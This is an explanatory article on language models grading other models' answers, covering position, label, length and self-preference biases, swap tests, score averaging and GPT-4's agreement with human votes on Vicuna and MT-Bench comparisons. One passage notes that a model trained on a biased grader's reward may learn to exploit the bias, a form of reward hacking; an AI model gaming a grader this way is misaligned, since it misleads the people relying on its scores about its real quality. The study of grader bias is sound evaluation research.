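# GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as graders of other models' answers: position bias, source labels, and what swapping labels corrects

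## What it means for one language model to grade another

Model grading means asking one language model to evaluate text written by another. The evaluating model, called the grader here, receives a question, one or more answers and instructions. It returns a score or a choice, usually with a short explanation. Many researchers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and the grader a judge or an evaluator. The method spread in 2023, when researchers began to use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, as graders. They soon found that details unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, could change the verdict.

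### Why researchers turned to model graders

A program can grade a multiple-choice question against an answer key, or grade code by running tests on it. But some questions can't be graded this way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. One of them asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. It has no answer key, and many quite different posts would be good answers.

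BLEU and ROUGE, the two best-known older automatic measures, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. They take little compute but do poorly on open-ended tasks, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*. For example, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings, while two good blog posts about Hawaii may share very few words.

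Multiple-choice tests have a different weakness: they can miss what users like about a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a model without chat training, with a version of the chatbot Vicuna made by training LLaMA further on only about 3,000 conversations. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's average grade for the models' MT-Bench answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The researchers concluded only that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4's grades therefore reflected something that MMLU missed, but it is hard to say how much of it was quality and how much was style.

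People can judge open-ended answers, but using them costs more than using a language model. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had three of their own team compare 80 pairs of answers. Each pair took about three minutes, or four hours for the set, at an estimated cost of $30 per person. GPT-4 graded the same pairs for $2 and GPT-3.5 for 10 cents.

### The two graders of 2023 and their successors

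OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The company had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022), so many papers of the period write "ChatGPT" when the grader was a version of GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the name for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. According to the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company was already using the model to help people evaluate AI outputs. It also published a template for "model-graded evals", and during GPT-4's training it used a GPT-4 classifier to supply part of the reward for safe behaviour.

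Both models are now obsolete as graders. JudgeBench is a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer per pair is objectively correct, so guessing would score 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that GPT-4o, the successor that OpenAI released in May 2024, picked the correct answer in 66.7% of the pairs, compared with 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched on. The old models are also hard to access. In its *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo for removal from its API on October 23, 2026.

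The practice has grown, and Subramanian lists model evaluation, data filtering and reward modelling, where the grader's score is used to train another model, as common uses. Developers also use graders as tests that a new version must pass before release, and to monitor live systems for regressions and policy violations, according to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) covers graders that check other models' outputs for quality and security problems. The best result was an F1 score of about 96% (F1 combines misses and false alarms), and the paper recommends allowing for that margin of error.

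In a benchmark, a biased grader puts models in the wrong order. The damage can go further in training, where a model rewarded by the grader may learn to exploit its bias instead of answering better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this danger as reward hacking.

### Three formats

Zheng and colleagues described three ways of setting up the task, which researchers can also combine.

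In pairwise comparison, the grader sees one question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The format works well for detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 190 for twenty. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which the grader still reads both answers together but gives each a score from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins.

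In single-answer grading, the grader sees one answer and scores it, typically from 1 to 10, so twenty models need only twenty sets of grades. But the scores may not distinguish two answers of nearly equal quality, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when a different grader is used.

In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues saw the need for one when GPT-4 graded mathematics. They gave it a word problem about the price of some books, for which the correct total was $280, and two answers, one of which said $295. GPT-4 listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct, although it reached $280 when asked the question alone. The researchers then had GPT-4 grade a pair of answers to each of ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 gradings. With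 the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the number of errors to 6. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate request and the researchers pasted that solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

Reference answers still help graders in 2026. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. On JudgeBench, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% without a reference answer. Eleven scored above 90% when given one short reference answer per question, written by GPT-5.6.

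### What can sway a verdict

The table below shows an invented prompt for a pairwise comparison, in the order in which the grader would read it.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide which answer to the question is better. Explain briefly, then finish with A, B or tie. |
| Question | Why does bread go stale? |
| Anonymous label, first position | Assistant A |
| Source label | This answer was written by GPT-4. |
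| First answer | Mostly because the starch in it slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm even when no water escapes. |
| Anonymous label, second position | Assistant B |
| Source label | This answer was written by a student. |
| Second answer | Great question! Bread goes stale for one simple reason, which is that it dries out. As the hours pass, water leaves the loaf, and the loaf becomes drier and drier until it is stale. |

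The first answer is better, and a good grader would choose it for its content. But a grader could also choose it because it came first, was labeled A, or had GPT-4's name above it, so a verdict for A would not prove that the grader chose it for its content.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. An anonymous label is a neutral tag, such as "Assistant A", that replaces the author's name. Label bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of that tag, regardless of its position. Most prompts label the first answer A, so to separate the two biases an experimenter has to change the labelling, for instance by printing "Assistant B" above the first answer.

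The source label is a statement, true or false, about who wrote the answer. The source-label effect is the change in a grade that this statement causes when the text of the answer stays the same. Deleting both source labels from the table would produce a prompt for blind grading, which is usual in benchmarks. For example, the standard pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues calls the answers only Assistant A's and Assistant B's. It also instructs the grader to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Such instructions don't guarantee that the grader will disregard these things, since the order effects found in 2023 appeared even with prompts that warned against them.

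Everything else that can mislead the grader is in the answers themselves. The best-known example is length. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour a longer answer that is no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and they added the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

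Whether this bias has gone away depends on how one tests for it. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found a correlation of less than 0.011, practically zero, for each of 21 graders. Yet Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Both results can be right, because length may have no overall effect across ordinary pairs but still mislead a grader when the weaker answer is more elaborate.

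An answer also carries its author's style, such as favourite phrases, formatting, or a habit of opening with "Great question!". If the author is the grader, this may lead to self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above output of equal quality from others. Zheng and colleagues called this self-enhancement bias. Equal quality is hard to establish because, as they pointed out, it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without making it better or worse. Self-preference is distinct from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. A grader might favour its own style without being able to identify it. Neither depends on a source label, so blind grading does not rule them out.

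A bias is not the same thing as a plain mistake, and Zhou and colleagues put the difference into a formula. Let Q be the quality of the answers, Z their irrelevant traits, such as tone or length, and C the context in which the grader sees them. An ideal verdict depends on quality alone:

J = f(Q)

An actual verdict may depend on all three:

J = f(Q, Z, C)

The grader is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdicts while Q stays fixed. Position, anonymous labels and source labels all belong to C. If the grader prefers an answer that gives 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake, it has misjudged Q, which is an error rather than a bias.

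Zhou and colleagues measured bias separately from error. They first recorded which of a grader's verdicts were right, judged by human preferences. Then they added an irrelevant cue that favoured the worse answer and counted how many of the right verdicts became wrong. GPT-3.5 was right 69.1% of the time before the cues were added, and 35.2% of its right verdicts became wrong across twelve kinds of cue. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the figures were 83.9% and 10.2%.

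### The swap test and its measures

The cue that experimenters can change most easily is position, because they need not touch a word of either answer. In a swap test the grader judges the same pair twice, with the two answers exchanged the second time. Suppose that models X and Y have each answered five questions, and that the grader returns these verdicts:

| Pair | Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Outcome |
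|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | same winner |
| 2 | X | Y | conflict |
| 3 | Y | Y | same winner |
| 4 | X | Y | conflict |
| 5 | X | X | same winner |

Consistency is the share of pairs on which both verdicts name the same winner, here three out of five, or 60%. The conflict rate is the share on which they do not, here 40%. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the conflict rate, count every pair whose two verdicts differ, so a win in one order and a tie in the other is a conflict. Published figures for the two measures do not always add up to 100%, because some researchers list unreadable verdicts separately.

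The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. If X beats Y on four of five pairs of answers when X comes first (80%) and on two of the same five pairs when it comes second (40%), its average win rate is 60%. Zheng and colleagues used a more cautious rule, under which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders and any conflict is a tie. By that rule, X has two wins, Y has one, and two pairs are ties, so X's win rate is 40% with ties included and 67% without them. All of these figures are correct, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows how order and ties were handled.

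A conflict rate does not by itself prove position bias either. In pairs 2 and 4 the grader chose whichever answer came first. Suppose that in pair 4 it had chosen whichever came second. The conflict rate would still be 40%, but X would win three of five in either position, so the grader would show no overall lean towards first or second place. Its verdicts would be unstable, as one might expect with two answers of nearly the same quality. For this reason Norman and colleagues report both the conflict rate and the distance between 50% and the share of all verdicts that go to the first answer. That distance is 20 points in the table, where the first answer wins seven times out of ten, and zero in the altered version, where it wins five times out of ten.

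Swapping the order of two answers can expose a position bias that repeating the question in the same order would miss. A grader that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every repeat and so look perfectly reliable, but swapping the answers would reverse its preference on every pair.

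## Vicuna against ChatGPT: the same 80 answers graded in both orders

In March 2023 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations users had shared online. Their announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna*, reported that the model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on scores from GPT-4. The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, estimation problems, and coding or mathematics. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer to each question next to a rival's and scored both out of 10. ChatGPT's answers earned 693 points in total and Vicuna's 638, or 92% as many.

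LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but it was simple to run and many researchers adopted it. Wang and colleagues tested whether reversing the order of the answers changed its verdicts.

### The prompt and the swap

In the Vicuna prompt, the grader reads the question, the answer of "Assistant 1", the answer of "Assistant 2" and then the instructions. It must rate the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and write two overall scores on the first line. It must then write an explanation, avoiding bias and making sure that the order of the answers "does not affect your judgment". But this warning is part of the request for the explanation, which the grader writes after the scores.

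Wang and colleagues ran this prompt on every question with the answers in both orders, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as graders. In the table, ChatGPT refers only to the model graded against Vicuna, not to the GPT-3.5 grader. Alpaca-13B is an earlier, weaker chatbot from Stanford.

| Grader | Vicuna's rival | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
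| GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

With GPT-3.5 as the grader, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second. Someone could therefore make either chatbot look better by choosing the order. GPT-3.5 graded most of ChatGPT's answers below Vicuna's when ChatGPT's came first, even though they came from the grader's own model family.

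GPT-4 had a weaker bias in the opposite direction, towards the first answer. The direction can vary for the same model, since GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer under the MT-Bench prompt. *Orca* (2023), a paper on training a smaller model with GPT-4's explanations, also reports that GPT-4 favoured the first answer, and that the Vicuna set-up puts the reference model first. If that is right, the order in the original evaluation probably put Vicuna at a disadvantage.

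*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning models with less memory, reports another test on the same 80 questions. GPT-4 scored about twenty systems against ChatGPT in both orders, and every system except GPT-4 itself received a larger share of ChatGPT's score when its answers came first. The paper's best model, Guanaco 65B, received 96.7% of ChatGPT's score when its answers came second and 101.9% when they came first, so the order determined whether it beat ChatGPT. The paper recommends reporting the average of both orders.

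### Why close pairs flip

A simple model explains why Alpaca produced fewer conflicts than ChatGPT. Suppose that an answer gains b points on its rival by coming first, and that X's answer deserves d points more than Y's. X's measured lead is then:

- d + b when X comes first
- d − b when Y comes first

The winner changes only if b is larger than the size of d. With a bonus of 1 point, a true lead of half a point becomes a lead of 1.5 points in one order and a deficit of 0.5 in the other. A true lead of 3 points becomes a lead of 4 or 2, so X wins in both orders.

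GPT-4's grades fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference between the two scores and found that order strongly affected the verdicts at differences of 1 point or less, while verdicts at differences of 3 or more were fairly stable. An inconsistent but unbiased grader would show the same pattern, so the evidence for a bias is that the win rates favored one position. GPT-4 showed no such preference when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca. Four pairs received conflicting verdicts, but Vicuna won 92.5% from either position.

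Changing the order of the answers can shift the scores a lot without changing the winner. In the *QLoRA* tests, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the FLAN v2 dataset earned 37.0% of ChatGPT's score when its answers were shown second and 59.6% when they were shown first. It was far behind in both orders, so a test that recorded only the overall winner would not have shown the difference.

### Reasons before scores

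Wang and colleagues proposed three remedies and compared the results with the majority opinion of their three annotators, who had marked each Vicuna–ChatGPT pair as a win, tie or loss. The table shows how often each method agreed with that majority.

| Method | Samples per pair | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, scores first | 1 | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Reasons first | 1 | 52.6% | 56.5% |
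| Reasons first, scores averaged | 3 | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| Reasons first, scores averaged | 6 | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| Reasons first, three samples in each order | 6 | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| The same, with people deciding 16 pairs | 6 | 71.3% | 73.8% |

The average annotator scored 71.7%, which is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to form the majority. Kappa is a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.06 and GPT-4 had 0.24. The average annotator had 0.54.

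As the simplest remedy, Wang and colleagues told the grader to write its explanation, or "evaluation evidence", before the scores, because a language model's output can depend only on the text before it and an explanation written after the scores cannot influence them. They also generated several explanations for each pair, with the randomness of the output turned up, and averaged the scores so that one odd explanation would count for less.

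With three such samples, GPT-3.5's conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0%. The scoring format seems to have caused part of the original conflict. When GPT-3.5 had to name the better answer instead of scoring both, its conflict rate was 50.0% even without reasons, and reasons reduced it only to 42.5%.

Later research found that having a grader explain its reasons first does not always help. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score two answers together, in both orders, and used the probabilities it assigned to all the possible scores. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, its accuracy was 87.1% with a short explanation first and 87.6% without one. They suggest that writing an explanation commits a model to one line of argument, which narrows the spread of its scores and can erase a slight preference.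 But some small graders that had to name a winner did much worse without explanations. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

Consistency similarly depends on the grader. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation from a set of newer graders and found that most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

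### Averaging over both orders

The next remedy, balanced position calibration, grades each pair in both orders and averages the scores. If the grader produces k scores for an answer in first place and k in second place, the final score is:

final score = (sum of the k first-place scores + sum of the k second-place scores) / 2k

Suppose X gets 9 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, and both get 8 when Y comes first. X's average is 8.5 and Y's is 7.5, so X wins. If the answer shown first gets the same bonus in both orders, the bonus cancels out.

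Balancing also doubles the number of samples, so the fair comparison is with the same number of samples in one order. GPT-4 scored 60.9% with six samples in one order and 62.5% with three in each order, a gain of about one question in 80. GPT-3.5 gained between two and three questions. Wang and colleagues concluded that balancing "effectively ensures that LLMs serve as fair evaluators". It does give both answers the same positions, but this comparison provides little evidence that it makes GPT-4 more accurate.

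One likely reason for the small gain is that the researchers randomised the order for the unbalanced methods and averaged the accuracy over 100 runs, so neither chatbot consistently benefited from its position. Asking for reasons first had also removed many of GPT-3.5's conflicts before balancing.

### Sending mixed verdicts to people

The last remedy gives some of the pairs to human annotators. To choose them, Wang and colleagues turned each of the 2k pairs of scores into a win, tie or loss, and calculated the entropy of the results, a measure of how mixed they are:

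H = −(p_win ln p_win + p_tie ln p_tie + p_loss ln p_loss)

Each p is the share of verdicts with that outcome, and an outcome that never occurs adds nothing. With three samples in each order, a pair has six verdicts:

| Verdicts for X | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 wins | 0 |
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 0.45 |
| 3 wins, 3 losses | 0.69 |
| 2 wins, 2 ties, 2 losses | 1.10 |

Using both orders matters because a grader that always chose the first answer would have an entropy of 0 over six samples in one order, but 0.69 over three samples in each order. In tests with GPT-3.5, selecting pairs for human review by their entropy across both orders worked better than using entropy from a single order, and both worked better than random selection. But neither measure can identify a pair on which all six verdicts are wrong in the same way.

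Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy (16 pairs) to the annotators. GPT-4's accuracy then rose to 73.8%, slightly above the average annotator's. However, the annotators' majority opinion both replaced GPT-4's verdict on those 16 pairs and defined the correct answer, so all 16 automatically counted as correct. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 43 of the other 64 pairs, or 67%.

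The rule still found more errors than random selection would have. Human verdicts on the 16 pairs it selected corrected 9 of GPT-4's errors, whereas 16 random pairs would have contained about 6. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 10 and about 7. Grading with GPT-3.5 cost $18.3, nearly all of it for three people to judge 16 pairs each. The paper calls this a 39% saving on the $30 it would cost to have one person judge all 80.

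Newer methods use the same idea to decide when to trust a grader. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap grader and passes a pair to a stronger one when the first grader's confidence is low. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the pairs.

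*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) needs only two gradings per pair because it uses the grader's probabilities instead of counting verdicts. It averages, over both orders, the probability that a given answer is better, and calculates the entropy of that average. If a grader gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50%, the most uncertain value possible. The method accepts only verdicts with entropy below a threshold, which is set using pairs with known human preferences. With a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. The method guarantees the target error rate only if new pairs are like those used to set the threshold.

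A grader's entropy may be high because the grader lacks information, which human labels can supply, or because people themselves disagree, which more labels will not change. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separated these two causes on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of new labels, choosing items to label by how much information the grader was estimated to lack removed 83% more error than choosing by total entropy. Simply choosing the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well.

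### What 80 questions can show

Eighty questions are enough to show that GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer. Vicuna won 41 times when its answer came first and 19 times when it came second. The verdicts from the two orders conflicted on 37 questions, so Vicuna must have won only from first place on at least 22 questions and only from second place on at most 7. A grader with no lean would produce such a lopsided split less than once in a thousand tries, and GPT-3.5's split was even more lopsided.

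The accuracy figures are much less certain. The usual standard error of a proportion p measured on N questions is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of GPT-4's 62.5% on 80 questions is 5.4 percentage points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, tends to be too narrow for small tests. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 52% to 72% here. That range includes both the 52.7% GPT-4 scored with the original prompt and the average annotator's 71.7%.

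All the methods graded the same questions, so an improvement could be real even where the ranges overlap. Judging that requires knowing how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the published totals give only the net change. GPT-4's overall gain, from 52.7% to 62.5%, is about 8 questions. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 8 verdicts became right and none became wrong, but if 20 became right and 12 became wrong, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The one-question gain from balancing is too small to distinguish from chance in either case.

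Results for single categories are even weaker evidence. GPT-3.5's accuracy on mathematics rose from 68% to 100% when it gave reasons before scoring and graded the answers in both orders, but coding and mathematics together made up only ten of the 80 questions.

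## MT-Bench: renaming the assistants and checking GPT-4 against human votes

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, the team behind Vicuna, published a more systematic study of model graders. They tested whether graders respond to an answer's position or to the name printed above it, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 human votes.

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight subjects, and each question has a follow-up. After writing the blog post about Hawaii, for example, a chatbot has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 voters, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions and earned $20 for every 20 they judged.

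### Separating position from label

A test of position bias works best on answers of similar quality, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, with enough randomness to make the two answers differ. Three graders compared each pair in both orders. The default prompt always labels the first answer "Assistant A", so the researchers then renamed the assistants and ran the test again.

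| Grader | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

The remaining verdicts were unreadable. Renaming the assistants removed most of Claude-v1's preference for the first answer, and the researchers concluded that Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A". Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4, which was consistent on 52 of the 80 pairs before and 53 after. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 37 pairs before and 41 after.

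The paper does not give the new names, which affects how much of each preference one can attribute to the label. Suppose the researchers simply exchanged the letters, so that the first answer became Assistant B's. Let L be the share of pairs on which the grader favoured the first answer minus the share on which it favoured the second. If position contributes p to this lean and the letter A contributes a, then roughly:

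- L = p + a with the default prompt
- L = p − a with the letters exchanged

Half the sum of the two results gives the position bias, p, and half the difference gives the label bias, a. For Claude-v1, p is about 29 points and a is about 46. For GPT-3.5 they are 41 and 8, and for GPT-4 they are 24 and less than 1. If the new names were neutral, the second test would contain no label effect. Claude-v1's label bias would then be larger, and its position bias would favour the second answer. Under either assumption, GPT-4's bias came almost entirely from position.

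These answers were hard to tell apart, and the researchers note that even people sometimes could not. When the two answers were identical, the graders always declared a tie rather than picking the first, so they seem to have needed some difference to justify a choice. In one example, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan. Its explanation praised whichever list came first for covering more topics, citing dress code and language for one list, and titles and eye contact for the other.

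Identical answers are therefore a poor test of position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used them to test five later graders and found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. It attributes the low figure to progress since 2023, but the 2023 graders would have passed the same test.

### How the prompt changed the bias

Zheng and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that left out the warning against position bias and the request for an explanation before the verdict. GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs, while GPT-3.5's fell from 46.2% to 38.8%. Asking for a score for each answer instead of a winner raised GPT-3.5's consistency to 55.0% and lowered GPT-4's to 51.2%.

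GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer with all of these prompts, although it had strongly favoured the second when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT. The scoring format cannot fully explain this difference, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first answer, by 33.8% to 11.2%, when it had to give scores on MT-Bench. The two experiments also differed in their wording, the assistants' names and the answers being compared.

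Adding examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) could also reverse the direction of the bias. Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments written by GPT-4, with one win for A, one win for B and one tie. GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5%, and its preference for the first answer disappeared (10.0% for the first, 12.5% for the second). GPT-3.5's consistency rose to 55.0%, but it now favoured the second answer, by 28.7% to 16.2%.

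The examples made GPT-4 more consistent, but its agreement with the human votes stayed about the same and each request cost four times as much, so the researchers kept the prompt without examples. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) similarly reports that, in most cases, examples taken from human judgments barely improved a grader's agreement with people.

### Where the order mattered most

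Consistency varied widely between subjects:

| Subject | Consistent | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Science and engineering | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

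The paper does not say which grader or which answers these figures cover, so they are best read as a ranking of subjects. Order mattered most where many different answers can be good. In mathematics an answer is usually right or wrong, so the grader has a firmer basis than position for its decision. But the researchers point out that graders' verdicts on mathematics and coding could often be wrong, even though the graders were more confident in those subjects.

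GPT-4 was also more consistent when the two models differed more in quality. When it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, it was consistent on 67.5% of pairs. That rose to 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Order changed the verdict on only one of the 80 questions in the LLaMA-13B comparison. This fits the Vicuna experiment, where a position bonus decided only the close pairs.

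### Padding, wrong sums and a grader's own answers

Swapping the answers does not correct errors that occur regardless of position, such as a preference for padding. In the test with reworded lists, Claude-v1 preferred the padded version as often as GPT-3.5 did. One of the original answers listed two processes in molecular biology, and the padded version described both twice. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more detailed and accurate, while GPT-4 pointed out the repetition and chose the shorter one.

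GPT-4's 2 failures out of 23 are encouraging, but with so few cases its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The test also used obvious padding. Soumik tried subtler padding on 50 pairs of answers, where the longer answer was nearly three times the length of the shorter one and elaborated on it without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. All five graders nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut off partway, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

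GPT-4 also accepted some wrong answers to math questions even when told to solve the problem first, possibly because it copied from the answers it was grading. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19. One assistant listed the right integers, from −14 to 4, but counted 20 of them. GPT-4 was meant to solve the problem independently, but it copied the assistant's working, including the miscount, and marked 20 as correct. When asked the question separately, GPT-4 answered 19. In reference-guided grading, GPT-4 solves the problem in a separate request, which prevents this copying and may be why that method produced the fewest errors.

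But this method relies on the grader being able to solve the problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, counting follow-ups separately. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. The researchers corrected them, added 160 finance questions with answers by professionals, and had experts mark 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. They then gave graders pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, in both orders. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

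| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's references helped only on questions it could already answer. On those questions, its expert-checked answers raised the graders' average kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for references written by people. On the other questions, its references were probably worse than none, because they led the grader to compare both answers with a wrong one.

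Zheng and colleagues could not settle whether graders favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some of their rivals, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, re-examined the released votes and also found that GPT-4 seemed to prefer its own answers. A higher win rate than people give is weak evidence of self-preference, because GPT-4 may have noticed real strengths that people overlooked, or valued detail more than they did. Separating these explanations takes controlled tests that hold quality fixed, which other researchers ran later.

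### What 85% agreement means

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Both the abstract and the team's announcement, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), give this figure. Agreement here means the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen voter give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Zheng and colleagues calculated it in two ways, shown here for the opening questions:

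| | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 comparisons | 85% of 859 |
| Two people | 63% of 721 comparisons | 81% of 479 |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

With ties counted, there are three possible verdicts, and a verdict that GPT-4 reversed when the answers changed places counts as a tie. With ties dropped, the only comparisons left are those in which the person chose a winner and GPT-4 stuck with one winner in both orders. GPT-4 and the person chose the same winner in 85% of these. Dropping ties removed 36% of the comparisons, including every one in which position bias had reversed GPT-4's verdict.

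Dropping ties also makes a random guess more likely to match the human vote, because it leaves two options instead of three. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, GPT-4 scored 70% without ties but only 49% with them.

The percentages and the numbers of comparisons make it possible to work out roughly what happened in all the cases:

| Outcome | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
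|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both a tie | 12% | 9% |
| A winner and a tie | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and a person chose opposite winners in only about a tenth of cases. Far more often, one chose a winner and the other did not, and this was equally common between two people. So the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other holds whether ties are counted or dropped, but the figure of "over 80%" depends on leaving out a third of the comparisons. On the follow-up questions, two people agreed slightly more often than GPT-4 and a person did when ties were counted (67% against 66%), and less often when ties were dropped (82% against 85%).

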